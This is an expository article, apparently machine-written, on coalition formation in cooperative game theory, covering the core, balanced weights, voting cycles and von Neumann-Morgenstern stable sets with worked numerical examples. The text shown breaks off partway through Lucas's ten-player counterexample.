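# Coalition formation in games with many players: why there is no general solution, and what that means for many AI agents

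## What a coalition game is and what a solution should tell us

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. The participants are called players, and they can be people, firms, political parties or states. Cooperative game theory covers players who can make agreements in groups. It studies which groups form and how their members share what they earn. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) gives cartels, lobbies, customs unions, political parties and public goods as examples. It also describes the literature as fragmented, which is fair because economists and mathematicians have proposed many solutions since the 1940s, and these often give different answers for the same game.

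### Two players, then three

In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how one of n players should play to get the best possible result. He counted roulette, chess and almost any event in which people act freely and affect one another as games (quoted in Kjeldsen, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, 2001).

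Von Neumann solved the problem for two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) illustrates the result with a penalty kick. The numbers are goals in ten attempts.

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kicker aims for the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
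| Kicker aims left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always aims right can count on only 5 goals in ten, because the keeper will catch on, while a keeper who always stays in the middle can hold the kicker to 8. The players can close this gap by choosing at random with the right probabilities. If the kicker aims right and left with probability 5/12 each and for the middle with probability 1/6, he scores about 7.2 goals in ten on average, whatever the keeper does. A keeper who uses the same probabilities concedes about 7.2, whatever the kicker does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that every finite two-person zero-sum game has such a number, which is both the most one player can guarantee himself and the least the other can hold him to. Each player can therefore choose his strategy without guessing what the other is thinking.

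Suppose that three people divide 100 by majority vote. Any two can take the whole 100, and a player alone can guarantee nothing, so the outcome depends on who joins whom. Ismail (2018), in *The strategy of conflict and cooperation*, points to a little-known part of von Neumann's 1928 paper that works out cautious play for a three-person zero-sum game and then observes that any two of the players could upset it by cooperating. With more players, there are more such opportunities. Von Neumann concluded that "a satisfactory general theory is as yet lacking", in Sonya Bargmann's translation. Kjeldsen notes that in 1928 he could prove nothing about optimal strategies for the general case.

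### The vocabulary, with three towns

*Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) gives a small example that can illustrate most of the definitions. Three towns, East, West and South, need water purification plants, and they can build separately or together. Costs are in millions of dollars, and the saving is how much less the towns pay by building together than they would separately.

| Towns that build together | Cost | Saving |
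|---|---|---|
| East alone | 20 | 0 |
| West alone | 30 | 0 |
| South alone | 50 | 0 |
| East and West | 40 | 10 |
| East and South | 60 | 10 |
| West and South | 80 | 0 |
| All three | 80 | 20 |

A *coalition* is a group of players who agree to act together and agree on how to share what they earn. East and West can form a coalition, all three towns together form the *grand coalition*, and by convention a single town also counts as a coalition. The *characteristic function*, v, maps each coalition to the total it can secure on its own. The last column of the table lists these totals, so v(East, West) = 10.

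Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced this function in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and based it on the minimax theorem. Nakayama explains in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games* that they treated each coalition as one side of a two-person zero-sum game against everybody else and took the minimax value of that game as the coalition's worth. In the majority vote, a pair can guarantee itself 100 against the third person, so v is 100 for every pair.

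*Transferable utility* is the assumption that a coalition earns one total, which its members can divide in any way. East and West can split their 10 as 5 and 5 or as 9 and 1, because either town can pay the other. Without such payments the game has *non-transferable utility*, and the model must list the combinations of payoffs that each coalition's members can reach, because one number per coalition is no longer enough. If a law made towns that share a plant pay equal shares and banned any other payment, the plant for all three would cost each town about 26.7. East can build alone for 20, so it would refuse, and the region would lose a saving of 20.

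A game is *superadditive* if two separate coalitions never lose by merging. The towns' game is superadditive. It would not be if the plant for all three towns cost 95, because the total saving would then be 5, less than the 10 that East and West save without South.

An *imputation* is a division of the grand coalition's total that gives each player at least what the player can get alone. Savings of 2 for East, 4 for West and 14 for South form an imputation, because they add up to 20 and leave no town worse off than on its own. But East and West receive only 6 between them, and they could save 10 by building their own plant, for instance 4 for East and 6 for West. A coalition *blocks* a division if it can give every one of its members more by acting on its own, so East and West block this one. If East gets 10 and the other towns 5 each, no coalition can block.

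A *coalition structure* is a division of all the players into separate coalitions. Three towns can form five coalition structures: each town alone, three ways of pairing two towns and leaving the third alone, and all three together. The total savings are 0 if each town builds alone, 10 if East pairs with either neighbour, 0 if West pairs with South, and 20 if all three form the grand coalition.

### Forming an agreement and enforcing it

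Suppose East and West have agreed to build together, which would save East 4 and West 6. South, left with nothing, offers to build a plant with East that would save East 5. If the agreement with West is a *binding agreement*, one that its parties cannot break, East has to turn South down. Ismail uses a weaker notion, in which a contract is binding if breaking it would leave a party worse off than keeping it. East would gain 1 by switching, so a penalty of 2 is enough to keep East in the agreement.

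Forgó distinguishes cooperative games, whose rules let players make binding agreements, from non-cooperative games, whose rules do not. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, adds that agreements in non-cooperative games must be self-enforcing, meaning that nobody gains by breaking them. He also says that non-cooperative models can include details such as who moves when, but their predictions may be highly sensitive to those details. Theorists leave such details out of cooperative models in the hope of reaching conclusions that do not depend on them.

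Binding contracts would not solve the whole problem, as Ray and Vohra show by separating the enforcement of an agreement from its formation. In their example, a group of firms might form a cartel, charge the monopoly price and split the market. Enforcement concerns whether a member will later cheat and whether the others can punish it. Formation comes earlier, when a firm that considers staying out has to predict whether the remaining firms will still form a smaller cartel.

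Three identical firms with no costs, for example, might face a price equal to 12 minus their total output. As one cartel they earn 36, or 12 each. A firm that stays out earns 16 if the other two act as one seller, but only 9 if those two split up as well. So even if the contract is perfectly enforceable, whether a firm should sign depends on what the others would do next. Ray and Vohra assume that agreements can be enforced, as most of cooperative game theory does, and study only how coalitions form.

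The cartel example also has an *externality*, which means that a coalition's formation or actions affect the payoffs of players outside it. A firm on its own is worth 16 or 9 depending on whether the other two join together, but a characteristic function can assign it only one value.

### Why Nash equilibrium does not settle the matter

Non-cooperative theory does have a solution that always exists for finite games, called a Nash equilibrium. It is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided players may choose at random, as the penalty taker did.

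A Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains a player could make by changing strategy alone. Suppose each of the three towns submits a form naming the group it wants to build with. A group gets a joint plant only if all its members name that group, and they share the saving equally. If every town names only itself, the result is a Nash equilibrium, because no town can gain by changing its form alone. But East and West could change their forms together and save 5 each. The game has equilibria for all five coalition structures, including the useless pairing of West and South, so Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no way to choose among them.

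Ismail also objects that Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player considers a change, which is hard to defend where the others can respond by regrouping. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston tried to repair the definition with coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which takes some group deviations into account. But the players who break away may make further agreements only among themselves, so they cannot recruit an outsider, which is what South tried to do with East.

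### Five tests for a solution

Serrano defines a solution as a rule that assigns each game a set of payoff divisions, which may be empty or contain one or many divisions. Some solutions are meant as predictions and others as recommendations, and a fair formula can be useful even if nobody would arrive at it by bargaining. Five tests matter for a theory meant to predict what players will do when they can choose their partners freely.

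1. Does the solution exist in every game? The core, the set of divisions that no coalition blocks, fails here, because some games have none.
2. Does it give one prediction? A stable set, the solution that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves proposed, usually contains several divisions, and a game may have many stable sets.
3. Does it withstand deviations by groups, and not only by single players? Nash equilibrium does not.
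4. Does it identify the coalitions that form? Kalai notes that in superadditive games the discussion turns to dividing the grand coalition's total, "ignoring the question of which coalitions would form". Yet this may be the very thing people want to know. In his example of a parliament where parties hold 12, 38 and 49 votes and a law needs 50, any two parties can pass it and no party can do so alone.
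5. Does it allow for externalities? Serrano deliberately leaves them aside, and the economist Eric Maskin, in a remark that Ismail paraphrases, named them as what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was missing.

Coalition games have no general solution theory in the sense that no known solution passes all five tests. Nobody has proved that a better one is impossible, so a new definition could overturn this claim.

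However, part of the list is provably impossible to meet if the test on group deviations is applied in its strictest form. In the vote over 100, any division leaves some pair with less than 100 between them, and that pair can block it. So no solution can exist in every game and also be safe from all blocking. It remains open whether a weaker standard that counts only the deviations sensible players would carry out can be met along with the other four tests. Much of the later theory is a search for that standard.

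Ismail's proposal, the cooperative equilibrium system, is a serious candidate. He proves that it exists for every game in a broad class, including games with externalities, and it specifies who teams up with whom. In his example, Firm 1 can enter a small market that Firms 2 and 3 occupy or a large one that belongs to Firm 4. If it enters the small market and nobody colludes, Firms 1, 2 and 3 earn 30, 40 and 30. Firms 2 and 3 would earn more, 60 and 40, by fighting Firm 1 together. But Firm 1 would foresee this and enter the large market instead, which would leave Firms 2 and 3 with nothing. Firm 2 therefore allies with Firm 1 and accepts 40.

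The joint fight by Firms 2 and 3 does not count against this outcome because Ismail admits only "credible" deviations, which he defines by tracing the chain of reactions that each deviation would set off. This standard is reasonable but weaker than safety from all blocking. His proposal has more trouble meeting the test of a single prediction. When players can act only alone, his framework reduces to ordinary non-cooperative games, which can have several equilibria. For example, two drivers are equally safe if both keep left or both keep right. His existence theorem does not show which equilibrium to predict. The model also needs the full order of moves and a utility function for every coalition in advance, so the description of the game already includes much of what the towns would have to negotiate.

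## The core: divisions that no group can overturn

With transferable utility, a division belongs to the core, meaning that no coalition blocks it, if the payments add up to what the grand coalition earns and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). Every coalition thus adds one inequality. The three towns save 20 by building one plant, and their inequalities are:

- East + West ≥ 10
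- East + South ≥ 10
- West + South ≥ 0
- no town gets less than 0

Because the savings add up to 20, the first inequality holds exactly when South gets at most 10, and the second exactly when West gets at most 10. The core therefore contains every division of the 20 in which neither West nor South gets more than 10. The earlier division that gave South 14 violates the first inequality.

In an 1881 study of exchange, the economist Francis Edgeworth described such outcomes and called them "final settlements". As Serrano recounts, Donald Gillies rediscovered the idea and brought it into game theory in 1959. Gillies and Lloyd Shapley, both mathematicians, gave the core its modern definition. The argument for using it as a prediction is that people who can freely form any group should not settle on a division that some group can improve on for all its members.

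### The three-player majority game

In the earlier vote over 100, any two of the three players could take everything. If we scale the total to 1, v is 1 for each pair and for all three together, and 0 for a player alone. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree to take half each.

| Deal | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 1 and 2 agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 agree | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
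| 1 and 3 agree | 2/5 | 0 | 3/5 |
| 1 and 2 agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Player 3 starts with nothing and offers player 2 a share of 3/5, up from 1/2. Now player 1 has nothing, so he offers player 3 a share of 3/5, up from 2/5. That leaves player 2 with nothing, so he offers player 1 a share of 1/2, up from 2/5. Both parties gain from every deal, yet after three deals all the shares are the same as at the start.

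Every other division also leaves some pair able to block. The inequalities for the three pairs show how far the total falls short of what a core division x would need:

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

Each share appears twice on the left, so adding the three inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. A core division would have to hand out at least 3/2, but the players have only 1, so the core is empty.

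Serrano calls an empty core a situation of strong instability, but real negotiations can still end. The bidding stops if players 1 and 2 sign a binding agreement at the outset, or if time runs out. The outcome then depends on who signed first or when the deadline fell, and the characteristic function doesn't include that information.

Now let each pair earn a, while all three together still earn 1. The same addition gives 2 ≥ 3a, so the core is empty if a is more than 2/3. Otherwise equal shares are in the core, because they give each pair 2/3, and at a = 2/3 they are the only division in it. At a = 0.8 the core is empty, even though a pair that breaks away earns 0.2 less than all three would together. The players can all agree that working together earns the most and still have no stable way to share the proceeds. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* uses this kind of game to show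 that superadditivity does not guarantee a non-empty core.

Ray also gives a simple test for games in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size. The core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group earns more per head than the grand coalition. If 101 people divide 1 unit by majority vote, the whole group earns 1/101 per head but a bare majority of 51 earns 1/51, so the core is empty.

### Balanced weights and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

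Most games are less symmetrical and need a more general test. One way to explain the limit of 2/3 also works for them. Suppose each of the three players spends half the day with one partner and half with the other. Under this timetable, each pair works half a day and earns a/2, so the three pairs earn 3a/2 in total. If a is more than 2/3, this total is more than the 1 that the grand coalition earns, and the core is empty.

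*Balanced weights* generalise the timetable. They assign each coalition a number between 0 and 1 so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions that include the player add up to 1. Serrano interprets a coalition's weight as the fraction of their time that its members give to it. The timetable is only a device for the test, and the players need not be able to follow it.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 proved the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which applies to games with finitely many players and transferable utility. Such a game has a non-empty core if and only if, for every balanced set of weights, the sum of each coalition's worth times its weight is at most v(N), the worth of the grand coalition.

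The weights need not be symmetric across players. Suppose player 1 earns 6 with any one of players 2, 3 and 4, those three earn 6 as a trio without player 1, and all four together earn 9. Player 1 could spend a third of the day with each of the others, leaving each of them two thirds of the day for the trio. The pairs would produce 2 each and the trio 4, for a total of 10, which is more than 9, so this game has no core.

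One half of the proof uses the same addition as the majority game. If a core division exists, we can multiply each coalition's inequality by that coalition's weight and add the results. The weights of the coalitions containing any given player sum to 1, so the left side counts each player's payment once and equals v(N). The right side is the total that the coalitions produce under the timetable. If that total is more than v(N), no core division exists.

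The other half follows from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Consider two problems:

1. Find the smallest total budget that would pay every coalition S, apart from the grand coalition, at least v(S).
2. Find the largest total that a timetable of those coalitions can produce.

The second problem is the dual of the first, so the two answers are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. The core is non-empty if v(N) covers the budget in the first problem, since the players can give any surplus to anyone. If v(N) falls short, the best timetable produces more than v(N), so every game with an empty core has a timetable that proves it. Ray proves this last result geometrically, with a plane that separates two sets of games. In the majority game both answers are 3/2, so an outsider would have to add 1/2 to stabilise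 the grand coalition.

There are infinitely many sets of balanced weights, but it is enough to check the *minimal balanced collections*. These are sets of coalitions that can be given balanced weights, but could not be if any coalition were removed. Three players have six, of which five are the coalition structures and the sixth consists of the three pairs. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (Laplace Mermoud and Popoli, 2024) reports 42 for four players and 132,422,036 for seven, so the test soon becomes impractical in this form.

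Without transferable utility, the theorem holds in only one direction. Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that every balanced game has a core, where "balanced" now means that the grand coalition can match the payoffs of every timetable. But some unbalanced games also have a core.

### Why convex games pass

In a *convex game*, a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. In symbols, v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions S and T. *Cores of convex games* (1971) describes this as an incentive to join that increases as the coalition grows. The towns' game is convex. West, for example, adds 0 on its own, 0 to South, 10 to East, and 10 to East and South together.

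Every convex game has a core. If the players join one at a time and each receives the value they add, the resulting division is in the core. If the towns join in the order East, West, South, they get 0, 10 and 10. West and South could not do better alone. If they formed their own coalition in the same order, each would join a smaller group than before and so add no more than before. Their coalition is therefore worth at most the 20 they already receive, and its actual value is 0. The same reasoning applies to any coalition in any convex game, so no coalition can block the division. The majority game is not convex, because the second player to join adds 1 and the third adds nothing.

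Ray gives a public good as an economic example of a convex game. People with the same tastes pool money for something all of them can use, and each person's payoff is the benefit from the good plus the money they keep. The game is convex because one more contributor adds money and also benefits from what the others have paid for.

Shapley (1965) found in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the core of a convex game has an especially regular shape. The centre of gravity of its corner points is the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the players can join. The corners of the towns' core, in the order East, West, South, are (20, 0, 0), (10, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). Their average is the Shapley value, (10, 5, 5).

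### Voting over policies

Voting on a policy can be unstable in the same way, even when there is no money to divide. A winning coalition is a group with enough votes to decide, and the core is the set of policies that no winning coalition would unanimously replace. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered how the core can be empty. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every policy loses to another and the core is empty.

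A voting rule's *Nakamura number*, named after Kenjiro Nakamura, determines how many options the rule can handle without risking an empty core. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) defines it as the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions that have no member in common. With three voters and majority rule, any two winning pairs share a voter, but no voter belongs to all three pairs, so the number is 3. Nakamura's 1979 theorem assumes only that no individual's preferences run in a circle. As stated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), the core is non-empty for all such preferences if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. Majority rule among three voters therefore guarantees a non-empty core with two options but not with three.

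A rule that requires a larger majority can guarantee an unbeaten option among more alternatives. If ten voters need nine votes to decide, it takes ten winning coalitions, each missing a different voter, to leave no common member. The Nakamura number is therefore 10, and an unbeaten option is guaranteed when there are at most nine options. But eight voters can then no longer overrule two. Kumabe and Mihara show that this trade-off is general. Unless one voter is a dictator, a rule under which one side wins every split cannot guarantee an unbeaten option among three or more. If some voter has a veto, all winning coalitions include that voter, and the Nakamura number is infinite.

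Policies such as budgets can take infinitely many values, so Nakamura's theorem no longer guarantees a core, but restrictions on preferences can still ensure that one exists. If an odd number of voters choose a point on a line and each prefers points closer to their own ideal, the median voter's ideal beats every other point. With two budgets to set, the policies form a plane, and there is no core for three voters whose ideals form a triangle. If a policy is not on the side of the triangle that joins two voters' ideals, both voters prefer the nearest point on that side. No policy is on all three sides, so some pair of voters can always replace it with one they both prefer.

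Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a core exists. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) lists his assumptions: finitely many voters, differentiable utility functions, and at most one voter whose ideal is the policy in question. Under these assumptions, no small change can defeat the policy if and only if all the other voters can pair off so that the two in each pair want to move the policy in exactly opposite directions.

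Five voters meet this condition if one has her ideal at the centre and the others have theirs one unit to the north, south, east and west. But if the northern voter's ideal moves a tenth of a unit east, then she, the southern voter and the eastern voter all gain from a small step away from the centre, east and very slightly south. A majority can then defeat the centre, and the same is true of every other policy. The assumption about ideals matters too. If two of five voters have their ideal at the centre and the other three surround it, no majority can defeat the centre even without any pairing, because it would need all three surrounding voters and no move benefits them all. McKelvey and colleagues extend Plott's theorem to continuous distributions of voters and conclude that equilibria would be rare there as well.

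When the core is empty, a series of majority votes can lead very far from where it started. Suppose that three voters are choosing changes to a schools budget and a roads budget, in millions. Voter 1 wants (0, 0), voter 2 wants (40, 0) and voter 3 wants (0, 40). Each prefers the proposal closer to their ideal, and the last three columns give each proposal's distance from the three ideals.

| Policy (schools, roads) | Votes for the change | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
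|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | start | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| (29, 29) | 2 and 3 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| (29, −28) | 1 and 2 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 |
| (−28, −28) | 1 and 3 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| (67, 67) | 2 and 3 | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

A majority approves every step, but after four votes both budgets have grown by 67. Nobody wanted either to grow by more than 40, and all three voters are much worse off than at the start.

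Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters judge policies by distance in several dimensions and the core is empty, some sequence of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, as recalled in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026). *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) weakens the assumptions, requiring only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Sequences of majority votes then connect almost any two policies, except under extremely restrictive conditions. Similar results hold for other voting rules under which one side always wins when the voters split in two.

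The voters in the table look only one vote ahead, but looking further ahead may not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies a setter who proposes policies in real time to voters who anticipate later amendments. There are finitely many policies, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. The setter gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if she can always find a change that she and a majority both prefer.

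*Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) reports that some scholars concluded from the instability theorems that a science of politics was impossible, while others were more optimistic. McKelvey's theorem gives weaker grounds for pessimism than it may seem, because it proves that a path exists but somebody still has to propose each step. A legislature that restricts who can make proposals, or that stops after one amendment, may never get far from where it began.

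### What the core leaves open when it exists

In the towns' game, the core includes divisions that give East anything from 0 to 20. It would therefore give a regional planner no information about how much East will save beyond the total available.

In other games, the core contains only one, extreme division. Suppose two people own a left glove each and a third owns a right glove, and a matching pair sells for 1. If either left-glove owner gets a positive share, the other two have less than 1 between them and can do better by selling a pair themselves. So the right-glove owner gets everything. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right gloves, the right-glove owners still get everything, although only one glove is surplus. If two more right-glove owners arrive, the left-glove owners get everything instead.

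This sensitivity is plausible if owners can undercut each other without limit, as in some markets, but less so if groups follow norms about sharing. Ray describes an alternative in which every coalition, including one that threatens to leave, must share its income as equally as it can without provoking others to leave. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right ones, a right-glove owner then gets 1/2 and a left-glove owner about 0.4995.

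The definition of the core also doesn't explain how players reach it. Abhijit and Kunal Sengupta proved in 1996 that in any transferable-utility game with a core, some sequence of blocking moves leads from any division outside the core to one inside. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello prove a similar result for voters who judge policies by their distance from an ideal policy, when the number of voters is even and at least four and the core is a single policy in the interior of the policy space. A finite sequence of majority votes can reach that policy from any other, though a single vote may not be enough. In both cases, the players may instead take a path that doesn't reach the core.

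In 1994, Motty Perry and Philip Reny specified a bargaining procedure in which any player may propose a coalition and a division of its worth at any moment. If all the coalition's members accept, they leave with their shares and the other players continue bargaining. Serrano reports that the stable outcomes of this procedure are exactly the core divisions if the game and all its subgames have non-empty cores and the players' strategies do not depend on the history of talks.

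Ray shows that the core stays the same even if we count only threats from coalitions that would not themselves fall apart, provided that only members of a breakaway coalition can split it further. If a smaller group would leave the breakaway coalition for something better, that group could have blocked the original division directly. The majority game's core is therefore still empty. When players 2 and 3 agree on 3/5 and 2/5, neither can do better alone, but player 1, who is outside the deal, can upset it by making an offer to one of them.

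### Making it costly to leave

One way to repair an empty core is to assume that a coalition loses something by breaking away, as Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed in the 1960s. The *ε-core* (epsilon-core) is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on when this loss is ε. Every coalition S apart from the grand coalition must then receive at least v(S) − ε. In the majority game each pair must get at least 1 − ε, and adding the three inequalities gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − ε), so ε must be at least 1/3. When ε is exactly 1/3, the only division in the ε-core is equal shares.

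The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε that leaves it non-empty. It exists in every game with transferable utility, but some coalitions may still gain by leaving. With equal shares in the majority game, any two players can gain 1/3 between them by doing so. The least core is a credible prediction only if something really would cancel such gains, such as a contractual penalty or the time needed to set up a new partnership. Otherwise it identifies the divisions that minimize the most any coalition can gain by leaving.

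The required cost can be large. When 101 people divide 1 unit by majority vote, equal shares give a bare majority of 51 a total of about 0.505, but those 51 could leave and take the whole unit. To remove that gain, leaving would have to cost the group about 0.495, almost half the total. Split equally among the 51, that cost is about 0.0097 each, nearly as much as the 0.0099 each would receive by staying.

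## Stable sets, with and without foresight

A division is outside the core if some coalition can improve on it, even if the improvement would not last. In the majority game, there is always another coalition that can upset such an improvement. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, an objection counts only if the division it leads to is itself acceptable.

An imputation y *dominates* an imputation x if some coalition can secure its members' shares of y by acting alone, and all those members get more in y than in x. A *stable set* is a set of imputations that meets two conditions:

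- *Internal stability*: no imputation in the set dominates another one in the set.
- *External stability*: for every imputation outside the set, some imputation in the set dominates it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted such a set as a "standard of behavior" (Ray and Vohra, 2013, *The Farsighted Stable Set*). Once people accept the standard, they cannot use one accepted division to overturn another, but they can always use one to overturn a division that violates the standard. *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021) interprets the set in terms of beliefs. Suppose all players regard the same divisions as plausible outcomes. A coalition will leave a division for a plausible one that gives it more, so no plausible division can dominate another. But it won't move to an implausible one, so players can rule out a division only if a plausible one dominates it.

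The definition of a stable set is circular, because whether one division is acceptable depends on which other divisions are acceptable. We can test whether a single division is in the core, but we have to test a whole set at once for stability.

Every stable set contains the core, because no division dominates one in the core. In a convex game, such as that of the three towns, the core is the only stable set. *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness* (Grabisch and Sudhölter, 2020) identifies which other games have an externally stable core. In the remaining games, either no stable set exists or every stable set includes some divisions that a coalition could overturn.

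### The majority game has infinitely many stable sets

The majority game has an empty core, but it has stable sets. If the total is 1, one stable set consists of the three outcomes in which two players split it equally: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

Internal stability holds because a switch between two of these divisions benefits only one player, who can't make the switch alone. If (1/2, 0, 1/2) replaces (1/2, 1/2, 0), for example, player 3 gains, player 2 loses and player 1 gets the same as before.

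The set is also externally stable. In any other division of the 1, at least two players get less than 1/2, because two players who each got 1/2 or more would use up the whole total, making the division an equal pair split. Two players below 1/2 can form a pair and take 1/2 each.

This standard would have stopped the bidding described earlier, in which player 3 offered player 2 a share of 3/5. If player 2 accepts, players 1 and 3 can replace the deal with an equal split between themselves, which leaves player 2 with nothing, so player 2 has a reason to stay with 1/2.

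Other standards discriminate against one player. Suppose that player 3 always gets a fixed share c, which is less than 1/2, and that players 1 and 2 may split the remaining 1 − c in any way. With c = 0.1, the set includes (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.9, 0, 0.1) and everything in between. It is internally stable because player 3's share never changes, and player 1 can gain only what player 2 loses. External stability takes two steps:

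- If a division gives player 3 more than c, players 1 and 2 together get less than 1 − c. They can take 1 − c for themselves and both gain.
- If a division gives player 3 less than c, player 3 can recruit whichever of the other two is getting less. That player has at most 1/2. Player 3 can offer the player 1 − c, which is more than 1/2, and keep c.

The second step fails if c is 1/2 or more. When players 1 and 2 have 1/2 each, player 3 can't take 1/2 and still offer either of them more.

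Each value of c from 0 up to 1/2 gives a different stable set, and any of the three players can have the fixed share, so the game has infinitely many stable sets. Every possible division belongs to at least one of them, because every division gives some player less than 1/2. The theory therefore rules out no outcome of the majority game unless we already know which standard the players accept. This is reasonable if standards come from custom or law, but a theory of coalition formation would then have to explain where the custom came from.

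### Parties and gloves

The three equal pair splits are more informative about coalitions than the core, because they predict that two players will join forces and share equally. They also apply to the parliament with parties of 12, 38 and 49 votes, where any two parties can pass a law. Under this standard, the smallest party gets as much from a partnership as the largest.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended the idea to other voting games. Their method, described in the *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"* (Ray and Vohra, 2015), assigns each player an amount so that the amounts in every minimal winning coalition, one that needs all its members to win, add up to 1. The members of the coalition that forms get their amounts, and everybody else gets nothing. For example, if one party has two seats, three parties have one seat each and a law needs three seats, the amounts are 2/3 for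 the large party and 1/3 for each small one. In the stable divisions, either the large party and one small party get their amounts, or all three small parties do. In some voting games, no such amounts exist.

In the glove market with one right glove and two left ones, the core gives the whole price of 1 to the right-glove owner, but a stable set can include other divisions. Suppose the two left-glove owners always take equal amounts, whichever of them makes the sale. The divisions that follow this rule form a stable set, and they give the right-glove owner anything from 0 to 1.

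Suppose the accepted division gives the right-glove owner 0.5 and the two left-glove owners 0.25 each. The right-glove owner could tempt one left-glove owner with 0.3 and keep 0.7. The other left-glove owner would then offer a better deal, for example 0.8 for the right-glove owner and 0.1 for each left-glove owner. The left-glove owner who accepted 0.3 would end up with 0.1 instead of 0.25. A cartel of sellers might hold together for this reason, which the core cannot represent. However, any fixed rule that gives both left-glove owners more when their joint share rises would hold the cartel together as well as equal sharing does, and each rule gives a different stable set.

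### Games without a stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered it essential that every game have a stable set: "There can, of course, be no concessions as regards existence". They had found one in every case they examined but had no general proof.

If players cannot pay each other, a game with only three players can lack a stable set. Suppose that two of three people can share a room, and that each would rather share than be alone. Person 1 prefers person 2, person 2 prefers person 3, and person 3 prefers person 1. If 1 and 2 share, 2 and 3 both gain by moving in together. From there, 3 and 1 gain by pairing up, and then 1 and 2 do, so each pairing dominates one of the others in a circle. Now suppose a stable set contains one of the pairings, say 1 and 2. It can't contain the pairing of 2 and 3, which dominates that one, or the pairing of 1 and 3, which that one dominates. But only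 the pairing of 1 and 3 dominates the pairing of 2 and 3, so nothing in the set does, and external stability fails.

With transferable utility, it took until the late 1960s to find a counterexample. The mathematician William Lucas published one with ten players, in *A game with no solution* (1968), and the full argument in *The proof that a game may not have a solution* (1969). Diamantoudi and Xue (2005), in *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, list the values:

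| Coalitions | Worth of each |
|---|---|
| All ten players | 5 |
| {1,3,5,7,9} | 4 |
| {3,5,7,9}, {1,5,7,9}, {1,3,7,9} | 3 |
| {3,5,7}, {1,5,7}, {1,3,7}, {3,5,9}, {1,5,9}, {1,3,9} | 2 |
| {1,4,7,9}, {3,6,7,9}, {2,5,7,9} | 2 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {9,10} | 1 |
| All other coalitions | 0 |

This game has a core, which consists of the divisions that give exactly 1 to each of the five pairs in the table and at least 4 to the odd-numbered players together.

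The difficulty comes from divisions outside the core that still give each pair exactly 1. In these divisions, two of players 1, 3 and 5 get 1 each, the other gets less than 1, and players 7 and 9 together get less than 1. The table shows four examples. It omits the even-numbered players, who get the rest of their pair's 1.

| Division | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Who can move to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
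| A: player 1 is short | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| B: player 3 is short | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3, 6, 7 and 9 |
| C: player 5 is short | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2, 5, 7 and 9 |
| D: player 1 is short | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 |

Nisan compares this to a game of hot potato. The player who is short passes the shortage on, and players 7 and 9 get a little more at every step.

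Now suppose that a stable set exists. It contains the core, but no division in the core dominates a division of this kind. No other division that the set could contain does so either, except others of this kind. So the set must include at least one of them. Say it includes A, in which player 1 is short.

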